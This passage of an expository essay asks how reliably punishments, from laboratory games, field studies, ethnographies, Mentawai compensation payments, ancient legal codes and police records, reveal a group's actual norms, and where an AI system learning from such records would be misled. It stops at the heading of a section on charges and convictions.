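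The pattern appeared in eight of the ten groups, but it probably does not reflect a norm of giving generously without giving the most, as an AI system might infer. Most of the unfair punishment came from 25 players who contributed less than the others, and 15 of them punished the top contributor at least once. They were not following the norm their punishments seemed to enforce. They may have disliked looking bad beside someone more generous, a motive Herrmann and colleagues also suggest.

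### Do people punish whatever is unusual?

On the conformity account, people punish behaviour that departs from what most others do, whether it helps or harms the group. If that is right, the students in Athens may have been enforcing a local standard of giving little. Antisocial punishment would then be good evidence of what a group expects, and an AI system could infer the group's norms directly from it.

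*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) tested this account in two experiments, with 544 and 495 participants. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma with a different partner each time. They learned in advance either that most partners would cooperate or that most would defect, and a computer program made 60% of the partners behave accordingly. After each game, participants could spend up to 3 points to take away ten times as many from the partner.

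Some people punish almost at random, so the researchers estimated this general tendency from the cases in which both players had cooperated and there was nothing to punish. They then separated it from punishment that responded to what the partner had done. For participants who cooperated with a partner who defected, the model is

P(punish) = m + (1 − m) · b

Here b is the general tendency to punish and m is the probability of punishing specifically because the partner defected. If 10% of participants punished after mutual cooperation and 55% after a partner's one-sided defection, m would be 0.5. The model has two similar parameters, one for participants who defected and then punished a partner who had cooperated, and one for participants who defected but punished their partner for defecting too. The second case counts as antisocial under Herrmann and colleagues' definition, although the target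 is not blameless.

Participants punished defectors when most partners cooperated far more often than they punished cooperators when most partners defected. If they had punished only to enforce conformity, they would have punished both equally often. They also punished cooperators slightly more when cooperation was usual, whereas enforcing conformity would have meant punishing them less. Both results held in the second experiment, where the partners could not punish.

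Some of the evidence supports the conformity account. Participants punished defection more when it was unusual, even if they had defected themselves. But the effect was small, and a similar effect in other experiments may result from the cost of punishing. When a punisher has to pay for each target, punishing every defector costs more when there are many of them. *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties* reports an experiment in which observers paid a fixed price to punish any or all of the players. They punished defectors almost exclusively, whether or not defecting was the norm. An AI system that compared how often people punish rare and common offences would have to allow for the expense of punishing every offender.

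These experiments count strongly against the idea that people punish whatever is unusual. They are weaker evidence about local norms, because a norm is what people expect of each other, and people do not come to think they ought to defect because 60% of strangers do. Participants had also spent their lives learning that cooperation is good, and a few minutes of instructions would not have changed that. Philippsen and colleagues suggest that cooperation is low in some societies because antisocial punishment drives it down, but that could not be the whole explanation in the 16 cities, where students who later spent more on antisocial punishment had already contributed less in the first round, before anyone had punished them. They may have arrived with different expectations or foreseen how the others would behave.

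Groups can come to disapprove of harmless behaviour. In the experiment reported in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, each contribution made both the contributor and the group poorer, so it was best to contribute nothing. Players contributed more when punishment was possible. In a second experiment, most participants judged that not contributing was socially inappropriate, whether or not punishment was possible. They may have carried over a rule about doing one's share from situations where it makes sense. An observer could correctly infer from the punishments that the group expected people to contribute, but would be badly wrong to infer that contributing helped the group.

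Supporting the conformity account would require evidence that the group shares the expectation. Asking the students in Athens what they considered an appropriate contribution would have provided some. Without such evidence, revenge and rivalry explain much of the antisocial punishment in these games, with no need to assume a norm against generosity.

### Enforcing a verdict one does not share

People may also punish someone they privately agree with. In the Emperor's Dilemma model, this false enforcement lets a few believers spread a norm that almost everyone dislikes. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy tested the model's assumption that people who have given in to social pressure will criticise others to look sincere.

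Each of 52 students graded three cups of non-alcoholic wine from A to F. The first two cups held the same wine, and the third held that wine with vinegar added. Before grading, each student saw the grades of four other tasters, who were actually simulated by a computer. These four gave the first wine an A or a B, the second a C or a D, and the vinegared wine a C. After the student had answered, a fifth simulated taster gave the two identical wines the same grade. Each student then graded the other tasters' ability. Half the students expected the group to see these grades, and half believed the grades were anonymous.

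Of the 51 students whose data survived, 27 graded the second wine below the first, and three of those put it below the one with vinegar. These 27 favoured the tasters who had agreed with the majority over the dissenter when their grades for the tasters were public, but favoured the dissenter when the grades were anonymous. The students who had not gone along with the majority favoured the dissenter either way. Some of the 27 would probably have graded the second wine lower without any pressure, since 11 other students graded it *above* the first, though the two were identical. But honest mistakes about the wine would not explain why the 27 favoured the dissenter only when their grades were anonymous.

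A second experiment, with 76 students, replaced the wine with a deliberately meaningless academic text, supposedly by a Harvard professor. Students who graded it privately gave it between a D and a C on average, while those who had seen four others praise it gave it nearly a B. Again, students who had praised the text graded the lone critic lower in public, but about the same as everyone else in private.

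Such enforcement misleads observers. In a third experiment, 45 students guessed how highly a member of an earlier group had privately rated the same text. The students guessed 7.7 out of 10 when that person had also given a critic of the text a low mark, compared with 6.3 when the person had marked everyone equally. An AI system that learned from human interpretations of sanctions would probably make the same mistake.

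The effect has limits. In a pilot, 18 students disagreed when the majority praised the wine with vinegar. So people may need some doubt about their own judgement before they will enforce someone else's, at least when the pressure is this mild. Criticising others also had no drawback for the students, and Willer and colleagues expect that fewer people would enforce falsely if it did.

Observers are also less gullible in some situations. The students in these experiments had to grade each other, so they could not stay silent. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, asked people online to judge fictional students who were discussing alcohol on campus. A student who criticised drinking when asked for an opinion seemed sincere. One who spoke up unprompted aroused suspicion, but only where people had reason to fear being accused of breaking the norm themselves. It would therefore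 help an AI system to know whether a punisher had volunteered or was doing a job, and whether people were accusing each other at the time. The 2017 study measured suspicion, though, and does not show that the suspicions would be correct.

### Favouring one's group and oneself

A punisher may also care about a norm but apply it unequally. *Parochial altruism in humans* (Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr, 2006) studied third-party punishment between groups in Papua New Guinea. Punishers protected victims from their own group much more than victims from another group, whichever group the offender came from. Offenders expected leniency from punishers in their own group and broke the norm more often when they faced one.

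If a record does not identify the victims, the norm will look weak and erratic. Offences will also be concentrated where offenders expect to get away with them, so a simple average of the penalties will make the norm look weaker still.

People can also enforce a norm more or less strictly depending on what they earn by it. In *Self-serving reward and punishment* (Chen, Lian and Zheng, 2023), a third party saw whether another player had treated someone selfishly or generously, then chose a number from 0 to 10. The third party's own income rose with the number, from 20 tokens to 30. In one condition the other player's income also rose with it, from 0 to 30 tokens, so punishing that player meant giving up money. In the other condition the other player's income fell from 30 to 0, so punishing was profitable. Third parties punished selfish players lightly when it cost them money and harshly when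 it earned them money.

Third parties gave up money to reward players who had been generous, which the researchers had not expected. The norm therefore had some influence even when it conflicted with self-interest. An AI system could look for that influence by comparing how the same punisher treats selfish and generous people when the gain from punishing is the same. Comparing the size of penalties between punishers with different incentives would mostly reveal the effect of the incentives.

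### Which data would separate the motives

The colleague who stopped speaking to the new employee might have had any of these motives. Suppose the AI system assigns equal probability to his enforcing a norm against volunteering and his taking revenge. If she has complained about him, his silence does not help distinguish the two, because he would be about as likely to snub her in either case. A snub from a colleague she has never complained about is more informative. If such a colleague would snub her 60% of the time under a norm and 5% of the time without one, a single snub raises the probability of a norm from 0.5 to 0.92. To make this inference, the system needs a record of past complaints as well as snubs. Since revenge may hit the wrong person, as in the public goods game, the record should include complaints that anybody made about the punisher.

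The punisher's own conduct also helps to explain the punishment. If a colleague works exactly the agreed hours and also criticises people who leave early, his behaviour is at least consistent with a norm of doing one's share and no more. If he regularly leaves early himself, he is more likely to resent being compared with someone who works harder, like the low contributors who punished the most generous players. But this test does not detect false enforcement, because someone who enforces a norm in order to seem sincere will usually obey it too. The wine experiment detected false enforcement through the difference between the students' public and anonymous judgements. In the office case, the system would need to know who could see the snub and what the colleagues say about weekend work in private.

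To detect rivalry or self-interest, the system would need information about what the punisher stood to gain. If a man is cold to a colleague who is competing with him for a promotion, his coldness is poor evidence of a norm. The reaction of a colleague who was not seeking the promotion would be better evidence.

Group membership is the hardest to interpret. Suppose the record shows which team everyone belongs to, and people regularly punish rudeness to their own team but ignore rudeness to another. They may believe that rudeness is always wrong but enforce the norm only when it affects their own team, or the norm itself may protect only team members. Both would produce the same pattern of punishment, so to tell them apart the system would need to find out how people judge the rudeness they ignore, for instance whether they privately criticise it or see nothing wrong with it.

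## Field studies, ethnographies and ancient codes

In the laboratory, bystanders took more from dictators who gave away less, but the bystanders were anonymous and the dictators could not retaliate. On a street or a railway platform, an offender can shout at a critic or follow him, so the laboratory results may not hold there.

### Litter on a station platform

Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, tested this at the two largest railway stations in Cologne. Actresses dropped litter in front of 404 passengers, each standing alone. Half the passengers saw a woman throw down an empty coffee cup, and the other half saw her throw down a large paper bag containing the same kind of cup and several other things. In half of all cases, some books then fell out of her shoulder bag, apparently by accident, which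 gave the passenger a chance to help her. A colleague standing a few metres away wrote down what the passenger did.

Other people surveyed at the same stations judged the bag to be the worse offence. It bothered them more, and on the whole they thought it deserved a stronger reprimand. But the passengers who saw the bag were no more likely to object.

| What the passenger did | After the cup | After the bag |
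|---|---|---|
| Reprimanded her, when no books fell | 18.6% | 21.0% |
| Reprimanded her, when books fell | 11.0% | 7.8% |
| Helped her pick up the books | 13.0% | 11.8% |

Overall, 14.9% of passengers reprimanded the woman with the cup and 14.4% reprimanded the woman with the bag. Two assistants who did not know the purpose of the study rated how harsh each reprimand was, and the reprimands over the bag were no harsher than those over the cup.

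Balafoutas and colleagues explain this by fear. They asked survey respondents who said they would be bothered but stay silent to explain why. Of those asked about the cup, 53.7% said they feared retaliation, compared with 67% of those asked about the bag. The difference was barely statistically significant, and people may not know why they keep quiet. But the explanation makes sense, since someone who throws a whole bag of rubbish on the floor may well seem more likely to react aggressively.

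The experiment was large enough to detect the doubling of punishment that the researchers expected from laboratory results, but it could have missed a difference of several percentage points. The two offences also bothered people to a similar degree, averaging 2.0 for the cup and 2.2 for the bag on a scale from 0 to 3. So reprimands from strangers may be useless for ranking two kinds of littering but still distinguish littering from assault.

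Many passengers seem to have punished the woman by leaving her to pick up her own books. In an earlier experiment at the same place, 42.9% of passengers helped an actress who had not littered. Only about 12% helped one who had. This suggests that roughly 30 passengers in 100 withheld help because of the litter, whereas only 9 in 100 said anything when books fell. An observer could not have identified those 30, because 88 in 100 did not help, and about 57 of them would not have helped a woman who had not littered either. Only about a third of the passengers who ignored the books were punishing the woman, and an AI system watching the platform would have needed the figure for women who had not littered to detect any punishment.

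### Gossip, avoidance and confrontation

People who know an offender have more ways to respond. For *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) sent 257 Dutch adults a short survey every evening for two weeks about whether anyone had wronged them that day and whether they had seen or heard of anyone wronging someone else. The participants reported about 1,500 violations by relatives, friends, colleagues and strangers.

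Participants had gossiped about the offender in 44.1% of cases, confronted the offender in 35.4% and avoided the offender in 34.8%. When they had been present at the violation, they were about as likely to confront the offender as to gossip. Confrontation was much rarer when one stranger had wronged another, the situation that most resembles third-party punishment in the laboratory.

The more wrong participants thought an act was, the more likely they were to gossip about the offender or avoid them, and the less likely they were to confront them. This last effect was small, but a reader of sanction records would expect the opposite. Participants confronted offenders more when they were the victims themselves or valued the offender more. They also did so more when they had more power than the offender, while those with less power gossiped and kept away.

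These are self-reports, and asking people about wrongdoing every evening may have made them notice it more and respond more often. The figure for gossip is also generous, because it includes anyone who told another person what had happened, even if only to ask for advice. Still, the study suggests that the most common sanctions are among the least likely to be recorded. People gossip when the offender is absent, and avoiding a colleague at lunch creates no record. A confrontation is more likely to be recorded, because one of the people involved may make a complaint that is kept on file.

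The Dutch results suggest that serious offences are more likely than trivial ones to go unrecorded, so a larger record probably wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the staff of an office tell each other off in the group chat for leaving dirty cups in the sink, but warn newcomers in private about a manager who bullies people. An AI system that learned the office's norms from the chat would miss the staff's disapproval of bullying.

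People also pick up ways of punishing from those around them. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) showed 314 people in Quebec descriptions of 17 minor offences, such as swearing at a children's daycare. Participants rated how inappropriate each act was and said whether they would do nothing, gossip, avoid the offender or make a cutting remark. They then guessed how earlier participants had reacted to 22 other offences, and saw the real answers. The researchers had picked these answers so that 15 of the 22 showed the same kind of punishment, which was gossip for one group, avoidance for another and confrontation for the third. Finally, participants judged the original 17 offences again.

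At the start, participants chose to do nothing in 73% of cases. After seeing other people punish, they punished more, mostly in the way they had seen. In the group that saw gossip, the estimated chance of choosing gossip for a typical offence rose from 2.6% to 6.0%. It rose by about one percentage point in each of the other two groups. The effects for avoidance and confrontation were smaller and less clear. These are small changes in what people said they would do, and 293 of the 314 participants were women, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

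Participants changed how they would respond to the offences, but on average they did not think the offences any worse than before. The only exception was that they rated offences slightly worse if they had first let them pass and later chose to punish them. An AI system that detected a doubling of gossip about swearing within a month might therefore infer that the community had become less tolerant of swearing, when its members had only copied each other's habits.

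### Inferring morality from penalties and disputes

If everyday sanctions mostly go unrecorded, researchers can instead study the penalties that a society writes down or remembers. Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, could not observe a society's shared morality directly, so in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893) he used its law as a visible index. He took laws that make offenders suffer as a sign of strong common beliefs, which a crime offends, and laws that only make offenders repair the damage as a sign of a society held together by its division of labour. He expected the first kind to dominate in simple societies and the second to grow as societies became more complex.

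Garfield, Ringen and colleagues (2023), in *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, point out that Durkheim drew on a narrow range of cases, mainly ancient Egypt, imperial Rome and European monarchies. They also describe a 1975 study of 48 societies in which Steven Spitzer tested predictions he had derived from Durkheim. The study supported none of them. Punishment did not become milder as societies became more complex, and more differentiated societies tended to punish more harshly.

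This refutes Durkheim's history of punishment but not the index, because complex societies might share more morality than Durkheim thought. But it seems more likely that the harshness of penalties also depends on how much power rulers have over everyone else. If so, an AI system that used the severity of a country's laws to measure how strongly its people agreed would partly be measuring the strength of the state.

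The lawyer Karl Llewellyn and the anthropologist E. Adamson Hoebel started from disputes instead. For *The Cheyenne Way* (1941), they collected accounts of past quarrels and crimes among the Cheyenne of the North American plains, and asked what the trouble had been in each case and what people had done about it. People who are asked to state their rules may describe ideals that nobody enforces. Their trouble-case method protects an observer from mistaking such ideals for enforced rules, because a dispute shows what someone was prepared to fight over and how others reacted.

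Like other sanction records, a collection of disputes still leaves out the rules that everyone follows. It may also overrepresent serious disputes, since people may remember a killing for generations but forget a quarrel over a borrowed pot within a week.

### What ethnographers wrote down

Garfield and colleagues made a larger comparison, using one ethnography for each of 131 mostly non-industrial societies. They searched each ethnography for five kinds of offence: adultery, rape, cowardice in war, breaking religious rules and breaking food rules. They also noted whether it described punishment through loss of reputation, loss of property, physical harm or execution.

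Adultery came up in 59% of the ethnographies and cowardice in war in only 7%. Physical punishment appeared in 38%, material punishment in 35% and execution in 34%. Reputational punishment appeared in only 25%, although the Dutch participants gossiped more than they did anything else.

The societies are very different from the Netherlands, but that is probably not the whole explanation. Singh and Garfield (2022) report that the anthropologist Polly Wiessner found gossip and other verbal sanctions to be common among the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana. Garfield and colleagues suspect that ethnographers often didn't know what people were telling each other in private. An outsider who spends a year in a village will hear about an execution, even one from long ago, but may never hear what two sisters say about their neighbour.

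The ethnographies also almost never discuss a kind of offence without describing its punishment. Only one of the 131 texts stated that a particular punishment did *not* occur. These societies may have punished nearly every kind of offence that the researchers looked for, or ethnographers may have thought an offence worth writing about only when somebody had been punished for it. An AI system trained on these books would rarely see people leave an offence unpunished, so it could not estimate how often they did.

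Longer ethnographies were more likely to mention each kind of punishment. A strict society described in a short book could therefore look more lenient than an easygoing society described in a long one. Garfield and colleagues allowed for length in their analysis, and a system that learned from such texts would have to do the same.

The kind of punishment depended partly on how people lived. Material punishment was more common in societies that stored food, perhaps because people there had something to lose. Reputational punishment was more common in egalitarian societies and in those without stored food. A society that ridicules adulterers may therefore object to adultery as much as one that fines them, but have no goods to collect as fines. There was also moderate evidence that execution was more common in societies with social classes, the opposite of what Durkheim's theory suggests.

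Culturally related societies showed little similarity in how they punished, which suggests that punishments change quickly. An AI system therefore could not safely fill a gap in one society's record with the customs of related societies.

### Payments among the Mentawai

Ethnographies usually summarise what people do, but Singh and Garfield collected individual cases among the Mentawai, who grow crops, hunt and raise pigs on the Indonesian island of Siberut. Singh lived there for a total of 12 months and interviewed 95 people about wrongs they had committed, suffered or heard of. The interviews produced 444 cases, of which the researchers considered 302 reliable.

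When someone steals a pig, sleeps with another man's wife or is thought to have used sorcery, the victim can demand a payment called *tulou*. By custom it should be worth twice what was lost, half as replacement and half as penalty. Offenders paid in 249 of the 302 cases. The researchers found no third-party punishment. Only the victim or the victim's spouse and close relatives ever demanded payment, and when four offenders refused to pay, the victim or the victim's immediate family seized their property.

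Outsiders helped settle disputes instead. About half of the cases with enough information involved a mediator, often a shaman or an elder. Mediators who were not government officials usually came from a clan uninvolved in the dispute.

One case shows how people settled the size of a payment. A man's deer trap killed a cow, the only one in the area and worth about ten large sows. He told the owner at once. The owner's family demanded, among other things, two cows, a chainsaw, several pigs and some large cooking woks. Two local officials led a two-and-a-half-hour discussion. Towards the end, the owner's eldest son agreed to drop the demand for the chainsaw and one of the cows, saying that he wanted good relations between the families. Someone who saw only the final payment would learn roughly what a cow was worth, but not how wrong people thought it was to set the trap there or how much the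 owner's family had given up for the sake of peace.

Singh and Garfield conclude that the payments serve more to repair relationships than to enforce norms. The odds of any payment were only a little over half as high when both sides belonged to the same clan, where the relationship could survive without one. When the researchers asked 36 people why a payment had been unusually large or small, eight mentioned kinship and only one said it was the rule. Singh and Garfield acknowledge that people may just dislike taking things from relatives. In either case, an AI system would be wrong to infer that the Mentawai think it acceptable to steal from their own clan.

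A payment can follow an act that the offender's own community accepts. A Mentawai woman visited another community during a burial and left a token to announce that she had been there. Her community saw nothing wrong with this, but her hosts were offended and demanded a payment, which her brothers made. The record of that payment is evidence of the hosts' norm, not her community's.

Failure to share food is also largely missing from the list of offences. Sharing food is one of the main ways the Mentawai cooperate, perhaps the most important, but people who don't share almost never have to pay. An AI system that learned Mentawai norms from the payments would learn how to respond to the theft of a chicken but might not learn that it should share food.

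The study could not measure whether neighbours thought less of an offender or quietly avoided him, and it dealt mainly with private wrongs, such as theft and adultery. Singh and Garfield contrast this with research on the Turkana, East African herders whose communities punished men who behaved badly on raids. Everyone there depended on the raiders, so everyone had a reason to punish cowards.

### Is punishment by outsiders rare?

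*Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology* seems to contradict the Mentawai study. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues had coders read 3,961 passages about 60 mostly non-industrial societies. They found third-party punishment in about 94% of the societies and punishment by victims in about 67%.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues counted a society if at least two passages described third-party punishment, even if it happened only once in a generation, and they included passages about what ought to happen to an offender. They also treated a victim's relatives as third parties, whereas the Mentawai study put close relatives on the victim's side. Their search terms included "sanctions" and "execution of justice", which would tend to return passages about official punishment. They acknowledge that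 ethnographies probably overreport public punishment compared with private punishment.

A society can have third-party punishment but seldom use it. In *Punitive justice serves to restore reciprocal cooperation in three small-scale societies*, Fitouchi and Singh found third-party punishment in 6.6% of recorded offences among the Kiowa of North America. An AI system that learned from general descriptions of the Kiowa might correctly learn that third parties sometimes punish offenders but badly overestimate how often.

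Neither way of counting shows whether the person punished had done anything wrong. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* reports that many societies let a victim's family demand compensation or take revenge without asking whether the harm was deliberate. Whole families may be involved, including relatives who knew nothing about the offence. The Mentawai do charge more for intentional wrongs, but they usually treat the accidental killing of livestock as intentional, and an offender's close relatives help pay. A system that assumed every penalty fell on a wrongdoer would misjudge the brothers of the woman who visited during the burial.

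### Ancient codes and modern intuitions

Evidence from outside the laboratory has so far given little reason to trust the size of a penalty. The best evidence for trusting it comes from *The Origins of Criminal Law* (2020), in which the psychologist Daniel Sznycer and his colleague Patrick compared ancient penalties with the intuitions of people today.

Their participants, from the United States and India, read offences from one of three legal codes, without the penalties. The codes were the Laws of Eshnunna, written in Mesopotamia nearly 3,800 years ago; the Tang Code, written in China nearly 1,400 years ago; and Pennsylvania's current criminal code, according to UCF's *New study offers clues to origin of laws*. Some participants rated how serious each offence was. Others chose a prison sentence for it, according to The Conversation's *Intuitions about justice are a consistent part of human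 nature across cultures*. The researchers left out anyone who had been to law school.

In *Hammurabi in the genome*, their own account of the work, Sznycer and Patrick report that offences participants considered more serious tended to carry harsher penalties in two ancient codes, the Eshnunna laws and the Tang Code. The match was substantial but not perfect. They conclude that lawmakers and ordinary people share a sense of justice that is part of human nature, and that lawmakers wrote it into their codes.

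The participants might instead have learned their intuitions from modern law and from stories about crime, which may have inherited some of their ideas from older law. This is less likely because the two ancient codes come from such distant places, but it is still possible. Whatever the cause, the penalties in a written code seem to be evidence of how serious people think different offences are. If the penalties were arbitrary, or served only the interests of a particular king, strangers thousands of years later could not have predicted their order.

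This fits the results from Cologne better than it may seem to. A passenger who reprimands a litterer has to deal with that litterer alone, and a worse offender may be more dangerous. A lawmaker can consider all the offences together and leave others to carry out the penalties. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that societies may have developed formal institutions partly because individuals do not punish serious offences heavily enough. An AI system would therefore probably learn more about which of two offences people considered worse from a legal code than from a record of who reprimanded whom.

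A match in order does not show that people today would accept the ancient penalties, because the match would be just as close if every penalty had been ten times as severe. A written penalty also does not show whether anyone imposed it, on whom, or how often, which are questions for police and court data. The comparison covers only offences that the lawmakers chose to list, so participants could agree with everything in a code and still object to something it allowed.

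The Conversation's article cites the Tang Code's offence of a master killing a slave as an example of cultural difference. An AI system that read the clause would learn from the penalty that the law restricted what masters could do to slaves, but not that owning a slave is wrong, because the clause takes slavery for granted.

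## Police and court data

Unlike a legal code, which sets out the penalties lawmakers chose, police and court files show whom officials actually penalised. An AI system could learn from millions of these files, but they may reflect enforcement bias, which means that some people are more likely than others to be sanctioned for the same conduct because of who they are. Bias can enter when police decide where to patrol, whom to stop and what to charge, and when a court convicts.

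### Tickets at the same speed

The police seldom record the offences they miss or ignore, so researchers usually cannot compare the people who were caught with others who did the same thing. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (*Science*, 2025) made that comparison with data from the ride-hailing company Lyft, covering 222,838 drivers in Florida and more than 19 million phone location readings. The researchers calculated each driver's speed from readings ten seconds apart, which gave them a measure of conduct independent of the police.

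They then matched the drivers to official records of speeding tickets. For each ticket, they picked the reading from just before the stop that was most likely to have caused it, preferring roads with the speed limit written on the ticket and then the highest speed. They also had to estimate each driver's race or ethnicity. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025), 45.7% of the drivers were registered voters in Florida who had reported their race. The researchers used these drivers to train a model that estimated race from information such as profile photographs.

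Minority drivers were 24% to 33% more likely to get a ticket than white drivers going at the same speed, and they paid 23% to 34% more in fines. These gaps are so similar that most of the difference in fines probably came from officers ticketing minority drivers more often, rather than from larger fines per ticket. If so, someone who had only the tickets and compared the average fine per ticket would have found almost no bias.

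The researchers checked whether minority drivers were more dangerous at the same speed, which might have given officers a reason to treat the groups differently. They found no clear difference in how often the two groups had accidents or reoffended, and concluded that at least some officers preferred to enforce the law against minorities. The evidence for that motive is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself, because the study included only about 1,400 tickets and a modest difference in reoffending would be hard to detect in so few.

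The gap is also small in absolute terms. Even the largest estimate is about one extra ticket in 28 years of full-time driving, because Lyft drivers have good reason to drive carefully and were not speeding in 85% of the readings. Among people who speed more, the same percentage gap would mean many more extra tickets.

### Records that begin with a stop

Most police data have no equivalent of the Lyft readings, because the records begin only when an officer stops someone. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows that such records can hide bias or even reverse its apparent direction. In a simple version of the argument, officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 minority civilians, and 100 people in each group are doing something serious. Officers stop all of these people. They also stop 300 minority civilians, but no white ones, for ambiguous behaviour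 such as glancing around nervously. They use force in 40% of the serious stops of white civilians, 50% of the serious stops of minority civilians and 10% of the stops for ambiguous behaviour.

| | White civilians | Minority civilians |
|---|---|---|
| People officers saw | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops for something serious | 100 | 100 |
| Stops for ambiguous behaviour | 0 | 300 |
| Uses of force | 40 | 80 |
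| Force per recorded stop | 40% | 20% |
| Force per person seen | 4% | 8% |

Minority civilians were twice as likely to experience force, but an analyst who had only the stops would conclude that officers were twice as likely to use it against white people. This happens because the minority total includes many extra stops of people who posed little threat.

Separating the serious stops from the others reveals only ten extra uses of force against minority civilians, the difference between 50 and 40. Analysts cannot tell that the other 30 were also due to race, because the record contains no white civilians who behaved ambiguously. Real records also often leave out what made an officer suspicious, so analysts may not be able to separate the stops at all.

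Knox and colleagues applied this reasoning to police stops in New York City between 2003 and 2013. An analysis that ignored bias in whom police stopped would attribute 10% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians to race. Their corrected estimate was 39%. For handcuffing, the correction raised the estimated number of people affected from about 10,000 to about 56,000.

The correction depends on the proportion of minority stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white, and the records do not contain this figure. Knox and colleagues took an estimate of about a third from earlier research. *Corrigendum* (2026) reports that a coding error made them use 0.35 instead of 0.32 for stops of Black civilians. Fixing the error changed some estimates slightly but none of the conclusions.

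They also assume that officers never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a minority person go. This is sometimes false, for instance when police suspect a white visitor to a Black neighbourhood of buying drugs, but leaving out stops for suspected drug deals gave similar results. Such assumptions would be unnecessary if the data showed how many people of each group officers saw, including those they let pass. Similarly, the biased forum moderator could be detected only with a record of the posts he had left alone.

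### Where the police look

Officers can stop only the people they see, so decisions about where to patrol affect which drivers can appear in the record. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) studied these decisions in ten American cities by comparing nearly 800,000 speeding stops with speed data from about 25 million trips by 270,000 drivers.

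In these cities, the share of driving time that people spent at least 15 km/h over the limit had almost nothing to do with a neighbourhood's racial composition (the correlation was 0.04). Cai and colleagues then modelled the number of speeding stops in each police district as

expected stops = T · exp(β · r + 0.54 · d + c)

Here T is the total driving time in the district, r is the proportion of residents who are not white, and d is the amount of speeding, in standard deviations from the city's average. The term c allows for differences between cities and years. The coefficient β shows whether police stop more drivers in districts with more non-white residents than the amount of speeding would explain.

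On average, a district where three-quarters of residents were not white had about 20% more speeding stops than one where three-quarters were white. But the cities differed widely. The coefficients imply nearly three times as many stops in the less white district in Mesa, Arizona, and about 45% fewer in Houston. Areas with a tenth of a city's residents accounted for 56% to 76% of its speeding stops, so the choice of where to enforce can create a large racial gap in either direction.

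The records still contain some information about conduct. According to the model, a district one standard deviation above its city's average for speeding had about 70% more stops. The comparison is imperfect because the trips took place in 2019 and early 2020, while some of the police data were several years older.

The same data show how an AI system could mistake police priorities for norms. Speeding accounted for 65% of traffic stops in Oklahoma City but only 3% in Chicago, probably because Chicago's police were using traffic stops for other purposes. A system that used these percentages to measure disapproval would infer that people in Chicago hardly mind speeding.

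### Predictive policing

If police use past records to decide where to patrol, an early imbalance can sustain itself. In the 2010s, several American police forces bought software that predicted where crime would happen. The best known, PredPol, used a model from the study of earthquakes that treated each recorded crime as a shock that made further crimes nearby more likely for a while. But as *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) recounts, critics pointed out that police, unlike seismographs, are not everywhere, so whether they record a crime depends partly on where it happens.

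Kristian Lum and William Isaac demonstrated the problem in 2016 by running PredPol's algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. In *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum reports that the algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to poorer, minority neighbourhoods, although estimates based on public health surveys suggested that drug use was much more widespread. Lum argues that the software learns the pattern of recorded crime, which may differ a great deal from where crime happens.

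Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that such a loop can arise even when officers record everything they see accurately. In their model, an urn contains balls of two colours, one for area A and one for area B. Each day a ball drawn at random decides where the only officer goes, and then returns to the urn. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. The probability that the next new ball is for area B is

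n_B · λ_B / (n_A · λ_A + n_B · λ_B)

where n is the number of balls an area already has and λ is the chance that a visit to it uncovers a crime.

Suppose the chance is 10% in A and 11% in B. If each area has half the balls, B gets 52% of the new ones. When B has 90% of the balls, it gets 91% of the new ones. B's share keeps growing, and in the long run the officer goes only to B, although A has almost as much crime. If the two areas have the same crime rate, the officer's time can settle permanently at a share that depends on chance and on how many balls each area started with.

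In a simulation with the Oakland data, Ensign and colleagues compared the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 57% of patrols to the first area, but the model ended up sending all of them there. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

PredPol replied that it excluded drug crimes from its predictions because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. This is a fair defence of the product, but it concedes that drug-crime records can reflect selective enforcement. Records of crimes that victims report also contain bias. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation based on Bogotá, where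 victims in some districts report crimes less often than in others. Prediction software found fewer hot spots in those districts, whatever their actual crime rate.

The Markup (2021) notes that no police force had used the predictions in Lum and Isaac's study. Two years after that study, PredPol's founders reported that, in a Los Angeles trial, the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the places to patrol. That result shows only that the software was no worse than the analysts, who may have been biased themselves. Semsar and colleagues add that the trial did not examine how long-term use of the software affects patrols.

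A simulation of 300 days in Baltimore compared predictive software with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers to places with many past crimes. Both produced feedback loops. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate over the period, but its bias grew faster. In some cases the feedback loop sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods, the reverse of the result in Oakland. An AI system therefore cannot correct every city's records by the same amount or in the same direction.

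Police are now also using AI to choose whom to stop. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol programme that uses software to scan licence plate reader data and flag cars whose journeys look suspicious, so that officers can pull them over. A system trained on those stops would partly learn what another program had flagged as unusual.

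### Charges and convictions

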